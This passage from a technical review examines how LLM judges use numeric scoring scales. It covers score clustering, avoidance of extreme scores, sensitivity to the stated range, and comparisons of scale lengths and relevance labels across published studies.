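Heaping alone loses little information. A judge that used only the multiples of five from 70 to 100 would still have seven levels, which lose about 2% of the true variance if the judge uses them evenly. The loss grows when a few values dominate. Suppose half the scores are 90, a quarter are 95, and the rest fall evenly on the other five values. Two random responses then tie 32.5% of the time, about as often as on a scale with three evenly used levels.

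The most common score also varies between judges. *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024), which worked mainly with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, plotted the grades for 1,000 student essays on a 1–100 scale. The grades again clustered on multiples of five, but the most common was 65, as it was on the paper's other datasets. That is near the bottom of the range that Stureborg's judges used, so one judge's most common scores can't be used to predict another's.

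### Where the preferences come from

Models pick up number frequencies from text. Under Benford's law, which fits many real-world datasets, a number begins with the digit $d$ with probability $\log_{10}(1+1/d)$, so about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in a 22-terabyte collection of training text. They gave six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often, but the models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral 7B's answers, for instance, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. Switching off a small set of neurons that favoured particular digits reduced the skew and corrected some of the wrong answers.

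Stureborg's judges clustered their scores at 90 and 95, whereas Benford's law would push a judge towards low scores. The frequency of numbers in a particular setting, such as marks or reviews, must matter instead. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) tested this by asking five small open models for random numbers. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 7B favoured the highest numbers available, Gemma 2 9B favoured both ends of the range, and Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B tended to produce 1. These preferences changed with the range, and changed again when the prompt also contained grading instructions.

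Even so, the numbers a model tends to pick at random don't fully predict its scores. When the same five models rated how helpful responses were from 0 to 4, all except Prometheus gave most responses a 3, whereas the most common human score was 4. Yet the models seldom chose 3 when asked for a random number. Asato and colleagues' correction, which makes the numbers a model often picks at random less likely and those it rarely picks more likely, therefore made 3 even more likely and helped little on this task. It worked better on rating summaries and judging how similar two sentences were. Models seem to have biases when grading that don't show up when they are asked for random numbers.

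A model's preference for certain scores also comes partly from *alignment*, the training after the first pass through raw text that makes it follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after alignment and finds that the preference was weaker or absent beforehand. Small changes to the prompt may not remove it. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), changing the order of the rubric or the labels of the scores left the overall pattern of scores intact for most judges, with Qwen3-8B as the exception.

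### A judge that used two scores

Newer judges can bunch their scores even more tightly. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), 26 LLM judges and three examiners graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a 21-level scale, from 0 to 10 in half points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nine answers a 3.5 and the other six a 7.5. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each used six different scores, GPT-5.4 Pro used eight, and the examiners used between five and eight. Only Haiku bunched its scores this tightly, and stronger judges used about as many different scores as the examiners did.

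Haiku's average score over all 150 exam answers was 5.03, within the panel's usual range, so the average did not reveal this problem. Reading a few of its written justifications would not have exposed it either, because they were coherent legal analyses. A simple count of how often Haiku gave each score would have exposed it.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe Haiku's scores as a pass/fail bucket. More specifically, Haiku may have chosen a tier from the rubric and written the midpoint of that tier's range. The rubric has eight tiers, and graders choose a tier first and then a score within its range. Four of the ranges are 1–2, 2–5, 5–6 and 7–8, and Haiku scored all 150 answers at one of their midpoints, 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 or 7.5. It gave 1.5 and 5.5 only a handful of times. If Haiku did score this way, the half points carried no information, and the more serious failure was that it put nearly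 every answer in the same two tiers.

### Scores that avoid the ends

Central tendency is a rater's habit of placing scores nearer the middle of the scale than they should be. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) looked for it in scores on the Clock Drawing Test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang and colleagues selected 597 drawings from a US study of people aged 65 and over, with about 100 at each human score, so a judge that matched the human scores would use all six levels almost equally. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored every drawing at temperature 0, with a short description of each level in the prompt.

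GPT-5 came within one level of the human score on 92% of drawings, about the same as the 91% for an image model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on human scores. But GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. It gave a 5 to only 22 of those 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to three.

Any imperfect rater would make some errors towards the middle, because a drawing that deserves a 0 can only be scored too high. The trained image model faces the same limit, and it erred towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Part of that gap reflects GPT-5's larger average error (0.67 of a level against 0.52), so the remaining effect of central tendency is real but modest.

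GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4, but to only 22 of those they had scored 5. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 can give the top score but often doesn't give it to drawings that deserve it. It seems at least as likely that GPT-5 and the human graders use different criteria for a 5. A judge that only compressed its scores towards the middle would give fewer 5s, but would still give most of them to the best drawings.

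Two changes to the prompt tested other explanations. The first added 30 scored example drawings, five for each level. Agreement on the true 5s rose from 22% to 52%, but agreement on the true 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. The second removed all medical language, in case it was making the model cautious. Agreement on the true 5s fell to 5%, and the average error rose from 0.67 to 0.82. GPT-5's scores also shifted toward the middle of the scale on a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

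For screening, a score of 3 or less counted as a sign of impairment. Sensitivity is the share of drawings with a human score of 0–3 that the rater also scored 0–3, and specificity is the share with a human score of 4 or 5 that the rater also scored 4 or 5.

| Rater | Average error (levels) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained image model | 0.52 | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 88% | 81% |
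| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 99% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 96% | 31% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro would have flagged 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, which would make it close to useless for screening. The false alarms come from good drawings that the judge scored 3 or lower. Avoiding the ends of the scale doesn't directly cause them, because moving a drawing from 0 to 1, or from 5 to 4, doesn't cross the cut-off between 3 and 4. Central tendency would matter more if the cut-off were next to either end, or if a doctor used the score itself to decide how urgent a case was.

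Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid extreme scores when they are aligned to human preferences. That fits the comparison of models before and after alignment, but nobody has tested it on the clock drawings. Judges also don't avoid the ends of the scale on every task. In the next experiment, GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, gave the maximum score to 78.9% of responses on a 0–5 scale.

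### Thirteen ranges for the same responses

If judges have favourite numbers, then moving the ends of the scale should change what those numbers mean. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, ran a thorough test of this. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and then graded its own answers on thirteen ranges. The prompt asked for one number between a minimum and a maximum, based on correctness, completeness and quality. It gave no descriptions of the levels and did not limit the judge to whole numbers. Only the two end points changed. To compare the results, Kim and colleagues put every score on a scale from 0 to 100:

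$$S_{\text{norm}}=100\times\frac{S_{\text{raw}}-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}$$

Across the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of normalised scores differed from those on the 0–5 reference range by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. The table combines the counts for the six benchmarks. Its last column gives the average score on one of them, Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult chatbot prompts.

| Range | Scores that moved by more than 10 points | Average on Arena-Hard |
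|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | reference | 97.4 |
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 93.3 |
| 0 to 50 | 10.0% | 94.8 |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% | 93.9 |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 93.3 |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% | 97.6 |
| −5 to 2 | 13.8% | 98.0 |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 14.6% | 94.9 |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 94.9 |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% | 94.3 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 16.1% | 94.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 88.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 89.9 |

Hardly anyone would choose the two ranges with the largest effects. People do use whole-number ranges that start at zero, and about one score in ten moved on those. Rounding doesn't explain those moves, because on the 0–5 scale, where each step is worth 20 points, rounding to the nearest step changes a score by at most 10.

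Chance might explain some of the score changes. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but they don't report how many scores change when GPT-5-mini grades the same answers twice on the 0–5 scale. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the 10% is due to the range. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), which reverses the numbers so that a low score means a good response, does compare its score changes with those from repeated runs of an unchanged prompt.

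### How a 7.0 becomes 80 out of 100

A separate experiment looked at the end points more closely, this time with 0–100 as the reference. Take the range from 6.2 to 7.2. GPT-5-mini's most common score there was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5% of responses. The normalised score is

$$100\times\frac{7.0-6.2}{7.2-6.2}=80$$

On the 0–5 scale, the judge's most common score was 5.0, which converts to 100. The most common score on each scale probably meant that the response was very good, but on the unusual range the judge used a familiar number just below the maximum, which made the converted score 20 points lower.

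| Range | Most common score | Share of responses | Normalised | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |
| 3.33 to 4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% | 100 | 12.4% |

The first two ranges are equally wide, so width can't explain the difference between them, but it does have some effect. When the minimum stayed at 0.74 and the maximum rose from 1.48 to 15.74, the share of scores that moved fell from 16.0% to 9.6%. In a narrow range, a small error in the raw score becomes a large one after normalisation. An error of 0.1 becomes 10 points on a 6.2–7.2 scale but only 2 points on a 0–5 scale.

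A preference for round numbers explains the 7.0 but not the rest of the table. On 3.7–4.7 the most common score was 4.6, which isn't round. On 3.33–4.07 the judge could have written 4.0, but it most often gave the maximum, 4.07. On 1.3–2.04 it did often write 2.0, but that is close enough to the maximum to normalise to about 95. Kim and colleagues say that the mechanism is still unclear. In practice, a range is risky when the judge's usual number for a good response is well below the stated maximum.

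### Which tasks and judges are affected

Kim and colleagues added two more benchmarks to compare types of task. On the four with checkable answers (two in mathematics, one in science and one in programming), an average of 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points. On the four that they class as needing more judgement, the average was 19.9%. The grouping is debatable because the second group includes IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, and these are fairly easy to check. IFEval had the highest figure of all, 26.0%, while Arena-Hard, which asks for open-ended answers, had only 9.9%. With IFEval in the first group, the averages would be 14.6% and 17.9%. Partial credit may matter more than subjectivity, since a response that follows two instructions out of three has no obvious score.

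Differences between judge models are much larger. Seventeen judges graded GPT-5-mini's answers to the science questions and one of the mathematics sets, first on a scale of 0–5 and then on one of 0.74–1.48. AUROC in the table is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Judge | AUROC | Moved by more than 10 points | Average move (points) |
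|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.919 | 13.7% | 8.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.900 | 38.7% | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.888 | 94.0% | 41.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.879 | 51.6% | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 15.7% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.696 | 99.1% | 56.5 |

The strongest judges are fairly stable, but better judges are not always more stable. Llama 3.1 70B distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones better than Qwen3-8B does, yet almost all its scores changed. Qwen3-8B was also more stable than the 14B and 32B Qwen3 models. These figures come from one very unusual range, so they probably overstate how unstable the older judges would be on 0–10 or 0–100.

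The language of the prompt also matters. When GPT-5-mini graded the same English answers with Korean instructions, the share of scores that changed on the 0.74–1.48 scale rose from 19.4% to 47.4% for programming and from 28.8% to 53.8% for Arena-Hard.

### Two changes to the prompt

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies on the three most troublesome ranges. In the first, they listed every allowed value (for example, 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2) and told the judge to choose from the list. In the second, they told it to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and something in between to a partly correct one. The table again combines the six benchmarks and counts moves of more than 10 points from the 0–5 reference.

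| Range | Original prompt | List of allowed values | Stated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 84% | 67% | 37% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 71% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24% | 21% | 16% |

Stating what the maximum means works better than listing the values, which suggests that the judge's main difficulty was not working out which numbers it could write. The benefit depends on the task. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, stating what the maximum means reduced the share from 64.8% to 3.2% for one set of mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. Judges can easily recognise a fully correct solution to a mathematics problem, while few chatbot answers are clearly perfect.

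These figures measure distance from the 0–5 scores, which were not shown to be correct. Since 78.9% of those scores were the maximum, a judge that always gave the maximum would differ from the reference by more than 10 points at most 21.1% of the time. It would do better than both remedies on the first two ranges. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from pushing the judge towards the top score, whether or not the response deserves it. Kim and colleagues did not compare scores from any of the thirteen ranges with human ratings, so their study doesn't show which range is the most accurate.

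Comparisons with human ratings provide some evidence that the range affects accuracy too. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 judges of summaries and found that their scores were highly sensitive to shifts in the range, such as a move to 2–4. Models from the same family had similar biases, so he used one model's scores to cancel the bias in another's. This raised the rank correlation with human ratings by up to 11.7% in relative terms, averaged over several ranges. The improvement suggests that the effect of the range had made the scores less accurate, at least with those older models.

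Changing the range affected comparisons between systems much less than it affected single scores. GPT-5-mini graded eight systems on one set of mathematics problems and on Arena-Hard, and it ranked them in the same order on all six of the ranges tested. The gaps between their scores did change. On Arena-Hard, moving from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 lowered the average score GPT-5-mini gave itself by 7.2 points and the average it gave Llama 3.1 8B by 12.3, so the gap between the best and worst systems grew from 54 points to 59.

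## Experiments that compare longer and shorter scales

The experiment with thirteen ranges had no human ratings, so it could not show which range works best. Other experiments compare scales by how closely a judge's scores match those of people or other judges, or by how well the scores rank items. Some favour short scales and others favour long ones. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things, and the main result in favour of a 0–5 scale does not concern the number of levels.

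### Agreement with people on three ranges

Li and colleagues had their six judges and twelve graduate students score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Besides ToxiGen and MT-Bench, the benchmarks were STS-B (how similar two sentences are), MoralChoice (decisions in moral dilemmas), TruthfulQA (whether an answer is true) and SummEval (summaries of news articles). Every rater scored every item three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used the scales in random order, with about a week or more between rounds, which made earlier scores harder to remember. The judges ran at temperature 1 with reasoning switched off.

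For each item, the researchers averaged the students' scores and the judges' scores separately, then calculated the absolute-agreement ICC between the two averages. The last two columns show how reliable each group's average was.

| Range | ICC, judges against students | nMAE | Reliability, students | Reliability, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
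| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The 0–5 range did best on both measures of agreement with people, and 0–10 did worst. But the difference in nMAE was only 1.1% of the range, or about a twentieth of a point on a 0–5 scale.

The order also varies between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | ICC on 0–5 | ICC on 0–10 | ICC on 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
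| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Agreement was highest on 0–10 for MT-Bench, although that range was worst overall, and on 0–100 for STS-B. Among the individual judges, GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed best with the students on 0–5. Llama 3.3 70B did equally well on 0–5 and 0–100. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ICC was 0.002 higher on 0–100 than on 0–5, and Mistral 7B's was clearly higher (0.643 against 0.596). The choice of judge affected agreement much more than the choice of range. On 0–5, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.22 higher than Mistral 7B's, while no judge's ICC changed by more than 0.072 between ranges.

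Li and colleagues let all raters use fractions on every range. Their 0–5 prompt for MT-Bench explicitly allowed one decimal place, which gives 51 possible scores, whereas a judge that uses only whole numbers on a 0–10 scale has 11. The experiment therefore tests the numeric range, not the number of levels. It does not directly support a six-level scale of whole numbers from 0 to 5, because no rater was restricted to one.

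### How firm the order of the three ranges is

Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals for the pooled ICC of about 0.80 to 0.89 on the 0–5 scale and 0.74 to 0.86 on the 0–10 scale. These intervals overlap, but a test that accounts for both scales being used on the same items could still find a difference.

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the items again at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which gives another indication of the noise. Gemini's ICC on 0–100 was 0.704 at one temperature and 0.784 at another. That difference of 0.08 is larger than the pooled gap of 0.048 between 0–5 and 0–10. The 0–5 range still came first or tied for first in six of the eight combinations of judge and temperature, so its lead is probably not pure luck, but the ranges in second and third place switched several times. The pooled figures average six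 judges and should be steadier than these single-judge results.

The human ratings contributed to the poor result on 0–10. The judges' agreement with the six male students fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, while their agreement with the six female students fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on 0–10. It's hard to see why a range of numbers should affect men and women differently, and with six people in each group, one or two students who used the 0–10 scale differently from the rest could produce the gap.

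On summaries, the judges barely agreed with one another on any range. The reliability of their average was 0.573 on 0–5, 0.628 on 0–10 and 0.601 on 0–100, while for the students it was at least 0.930. Part of that contrast comes from averaging twelve students but only six judges. The reliability of a single rater, $\rho_1$, follows from the reliability of an average of $k$ raters:

$$\rho_1=\frac{\rho_k}{k-(k-1)\,\rho_k}$$

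On 0–5, this gives about 0.18 for one judge and 0.53 for one student. On summaries, the judges' average was closest to the students' average on the range where the judges agreed least with each other. An evaluator who picked a scale by agreement between judges would have chosen 0–10, which had the lowest agreement with people.

### Range and whole numbers varied separately

Lengthening a scale usually widens its range and adds possible answers at the same time. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) separated these two changes in a later experiment, *Change the Number, Change the Answer*. Five recent judges (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) rated 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Each length came in a whole-number version and a version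 that allowed any value in between, and each of those came with and without negative numbers. The researchers compared the sixteen resulting scales in pairs that differed in only one respect.

The researchers converted all scores to a range of 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between a text's scores on the two scales. They also divided the range into equal thirds, such as not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic, and counted how many texts changed category between the two scales.

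| What changed | Average move | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Length, any value allowed | 0.068 | 14.9% |
| Length, whole numbers only | 0.128 | 21.5% |
| Whole numbers or any value | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| With or without negative numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

The first row most closely matches Li's experiment. Changing only the numeric range, with fractions allowed, moved scores by about half as much as changing the length of a whole-number scale. Rounding must explain some of the extra movement in the second row, since rounding to a three-point scale, which allows only 0, 0.5 and 1 after conversion, can shift a score by up to 0.25.

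Rounding can't explain all of the difference between whole-number and free-value scores. On a 21-point scale, rounding to the nearest whole number shifts a converted score by at most 0.025, but switching between whole numbers and free values moved scores by 0.078. Some of this difference will be ordinary variation between calls, because the judges ran at their default or recommended sampling settings. The rest suggests that asking for whole numbers changes which score the judge picks, as well as how precisely it reports that score.

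The task mattered more than the judge. Depending on how the scale changed, 29–40% of toxicity ratings moved to another category, compared with 13–15% for political leaning and 8–10% for sentiment. Negative numbers caused the most problems for toxicity ratings. Jo and colleagues observed that the judges seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the midpoint, which pushed many more comments into the top third. They advise against negative numbers for any quality that ranges from absent to strong.

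These figures show that scores from different scales are not interchangeable, even with judges from 2026. They only compare a judge's scores on one scale with its own scores on another, so we can't tell from them which scale is the most accurate.

### Exact agreement between judges

*PersistBench* tests whether chatbots misuse stored memories about their users, for example by flattering a user's known beliefs. Its developers chose a five-level scale based on a pilot with 30 samples, in which the three judges agreed exactly on 40.0% of the samples with five levels and 13.3% with ten.

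Chance agreement drops by only three percentage points, so it explains little of that fall. Narrower levels could explain much more, even if the judges are no worse on the longer scale. To see how much, suppose each judge's score before rounding is the sample's true severity plus independent, normally distributed noise. With five levels, the three agree 40% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37 of a level, or about 7% of the scale's range. Keeping that noise fixed and dividing the range into more levels gives the middle column below. (The calculation ignores the ends of the scale, where scores pile up and agreement is somewhat higher.)

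| Levels | All three agreed in the pilot | Expected with the same noise | Agreed after grouping scores into buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 40% | 70.0% |
| 6 | 34.5% | 32% | 55.2% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 26% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 10.0% | 21% | 46.7% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 17% | 43.3% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 14% | 63.3% |

If the number of levels didn't change how the judges graded, the expected figure for ten levels would be 14%, almost exactly what the pilot found. The scales with eight and nine levels did worse than expected, but with 30 samples a figure near 20% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so neither shortfall is surprising. When scores are grouped, the results for five and ten levels differ by two samples out of 30. The pilot therefore provides no evidence that these judges graded better on five levels.

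The pilot also compared the judges only with one another. The developers later checked candidate judges against human scores, but only on the five-level scale and on a three-level scale used for a separate part of the benchmark. The judge they chose, Kimi-K2-Thinking, was not tested in the pilot. Five levels may still be a sensible choice for *PersistBench*, because a score of 3 or more counts as a failure and finer levels would matter only if they made that boundary clearer.

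### Putting items in order

When the aim is to rank items, longer scales usually do better. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, rate machine-written summaries from SummEval, which has 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles. GPT-4 rated their coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the researchers compared the results with expert ratings by Kendall's tau. Here are the averages over the four qualities:

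| Scale | Possible scores | One reply, temperature 0 | Average of ten replies, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1–5 with "strong" or "weak" | 13 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1–5 in steps of a third | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1–10 | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100 | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With one reply, the 1–10 scale did best on average, well ahead of 1–5. But the 1–100 scale did slightly better on coherence, and the scale with steps of a third did better on consistency and fluency.

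Averaging ten replies removed the 1–10 scale's advantage. An average of ten whole numbers from 1 to 5 can take 41 different values, so far fewer summaries tie. This suggests that the 1–5 scale did worse mainly because it produced ties, and that GPT-4 could make finer distinctions than a single number from 1 to 5 could record. However, the averaged replies also used a higher temperature, which may have hurt the longer scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

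The second and third rows show that the number of levels isn't the only thing that affects the results. Both scales have 13 possible scores, and a "weak 4" means the same as a 3.67, but the numerical version scored 0.413 and the verbal one 0.369. Changing only the notation made half as much difference as the gap between 1–5 and 1–10.

Newer judges also rank better on longer scales. Gondara and colleagues used earlier GPT-4 scores as the reference. Each prompt had roughly four responses, and picking one at random would yield a top-rated response 36% of the time.

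| Judge | Accept or reject | 1–5 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.5% | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.5% | 57.2% | 61.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 48.1% | 48.3% | 53.7% |

For the two better judges, going from two levels to five produced most of the gain. Going from 1–5 to 0–100 added another 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points, even though the prompt labeled every level of the 1–5 scale and explained only the ends of the 0–100 scale.

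On other tasks, adding levels can stop helping after five. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) replaced a three-level scale for chatbot conversations with five-level and seven-level scales. Five levels modestly improved reliability for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but seven gave no consistent further gain and sometimes reduced reliability.

### Relevance labels in search

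Search engines are a demanding test of ranking because the judge has to sort a long list of documents. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives each document a relevance label, and the documents are sorted by label. In listwise ranking, the judge sees a batch of documents in one prompt and puts them in order. Many researchers had concluded that listwise ranking works better, often after comparing it with pointwise scoring that used only two labels, relevant and not relevant.

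Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, gave pointwise scoring more labels. For each query, a keyword search supplied 100 documents, and GPT-4o scored the first 300 words of each. The measure was NDCG@10, which looks at the top ten results and gives more credit for placing relevant documents near the top. Its maximum is 1. These are the averages over ten public datasets:

| Method | Average NDCG@10 | Gap to listwise ranking |
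|---|---|---|
| 2 labels | 0.527 | 0.058 |
| 3 labels | 0.558 | 0.027 |
| 5 labels | 0.568 | 0.017 |
| 7 labels | 0.574 | 0.011 |
| 11 labels | 0.571 | 0.014 |
| Listwise ranking | 0.585 | |

Adding a third label closed more than half of the gap, and using five labels closed about 70% of it. Using more than seven brought no further gain. Two labels do so badly because they produce many ties. If a judge sorts 100 documents using two labels, dozens can share the top label, and the judge has given no information about which ten to show first.

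One dataset, Touché, showed the opposite result. Its documents are arguments on controversial questions, and the score fell from 0.427 with two labels to 0.359 with eleven. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their general instruction to judge relevance didn't suit a task about finding good arguments. If so, the judge used the extra labels to apply the wrong criterion more precisely.

They then compared an eleven-label scale with two forms of listwise ranking, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B as well as GPT-4o. Listwise ranking was significantly better in only 9 of the 40 combinations of judge and dataset, and it used about 3.4 times as many tokens. On two private collections of tax and accounting documents, however, it was significantly better in nearly every comparison, though often by a small margin. The relevance labels for these collections were new, so the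 judges were unlikely to have seen them in training, whereas the public datasets had been online for years. Adding labels to the scale therefore narrows the gap with listwise ranking but may not close it on unfamiliar material.

Every label in these experiments had its own description, so longer scales gave the judge more guidance as well as more levels. The two-label prompt defined a "relevant" document as one that addressed the query well, while the eleven-label prompt distinguished documents that covered "almost all aspects" from those that covered most, several or some. The experiments can't separate the effect of the extra levels from that of the extra text.

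### Why the results conflict

Two of the experiments used summaries from SummEval but reached opposite conclusions about scales that go up to 10. GPT-4 ranked summaries best on a 1–10 scale, while the six judges in Li and colleagues' study had their lowest agreement with people on a 0–10 scale. The type of task can't explain the difference because both experiments scored summaries.

The choice of agreement measure can change which scale looks better. Suppose people rate four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4. A judge on a coarse scale gives 1, 2, 2 and 4, and a judge on a finer one gives 1.9, 2.9, 3.9 and 4.9. The coarse scores have an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.92 with the human scores, but they leave two responses tied. The finer scores are all 0.9 too high, which lowers their ICC to 0.80, but they put the four responses in the same order as the human scores and so have the higher rank correlation.

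Ties add to the difference. Stureborg and colleagues compared whole-number scales, on which ties were common, and a longer scale reduced them. Li's raters could give fractional scores such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the short range didn't have this problem. PersistBench's measure instead counts identical scores from three judges as a success, so a short scale benefits from the same coarseness that makes ranking harder.

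The judges and samples differ as well. Stureborg's results come from one 2023 model, and Godfrey's comparison of scale lengths comes from GPT-4o. Nobody has repeated either with the strongest judges of late 2026, which may depend less on the scale or may use fine levels better. Stureborg used 1,600 summaries, while Li used 25 from the same benchmark. With 25 items, the ICC of 0.582 on the 0–5 scale has a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.79, and the ICC of 0.463 on the 0–10 scale has one of roughly 0.10 to 0.72. These intervals overlap so much that Li's summary data alone provide little evidence of a difference between the two scales.

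### Which decisions each result can guide

Li's experiment is relevant when a judge's score is used in place of a human score, for example to report that responses averaged 3.8 out of 5. It gives a mild reason to start with a 0–5 scale and allow fractions. Given the exceptions and wide intervals, evaluators who have human ratings for their own task should trust those over the pooled result. A few hundred items scored on two candidate scales would be better evidence than 25 items from someone else's benchmark.

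Choosing the best of several responses requires a scale fine enough to give them different scores. For a single call, the results on summaries and chatbot responses favour at least ten levels, and 0–100 does slightly better than 1–5 with recent judges. Several calls on a shorter scale can also separate the responses, but they cost more. For sorting search results, five to seven labels seem enough, at least when each has a description.

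Two-level labels can rank whole systems about as well as four-level labels, even when they often fail to separate individual documents. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) had GPT-4o label search results as relevant or not, and then on a four-level scale with a different prompt. When human assessors had put one document in the top category for a query and another in a lower but acceptable one, the two-level method gave both documents the same label 77% of the time. Arabzadeh and Clarke also used each set of labels to rank all the search systems entered in an annual competition. Over three years, Kendall's tau between these rankings and those from human labels averaged 0.898 with two levels and 0.901 with four.

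A third method, in which GPT-4o compared documents in pairs, agreed with the human order most often, on 71% of the same difficult pairs. But its average tau for ranking systems was lower, at 0.860. A judge that is better on individual items won't necessarily rank systems better, so each use needs its own check. Adding levels made almost no difference for Arabzadeh and Clarke's competition.

The *PersistBench* pilot is useful for little except designing a larger one, which should have far more than 30 samples and regroup the ten-level scores before any comparison. If the published result will be a failure rate, the larger pilot should measure how often the judges agree with people about which side of the cut-off a sample falls on.

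Jo and colleagues' results are a good reason not to change scales halfway through a project. Converting old 1–5 scores to 0–10 by arithmetic assumes that the judge would have made the matching choice on the new scale, but their judges chose a different category for about one text in five. Rescoring the old responses avoids that assumption. If that costs too much, scoring a sample on both scales will at least show how far the scores have moved.

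## Yes-or-no criteria in place of one graded score

With all the scales described so far, the judge sums up a response, or one quality of it, in a single number. A designer can instead split the quality into separate checks, have the judge answer yes or no to each, and have a program add up the answers. Whether this works better depends on how the judge's errors combine and whether the quality can be split into parts.

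### From checks to a score

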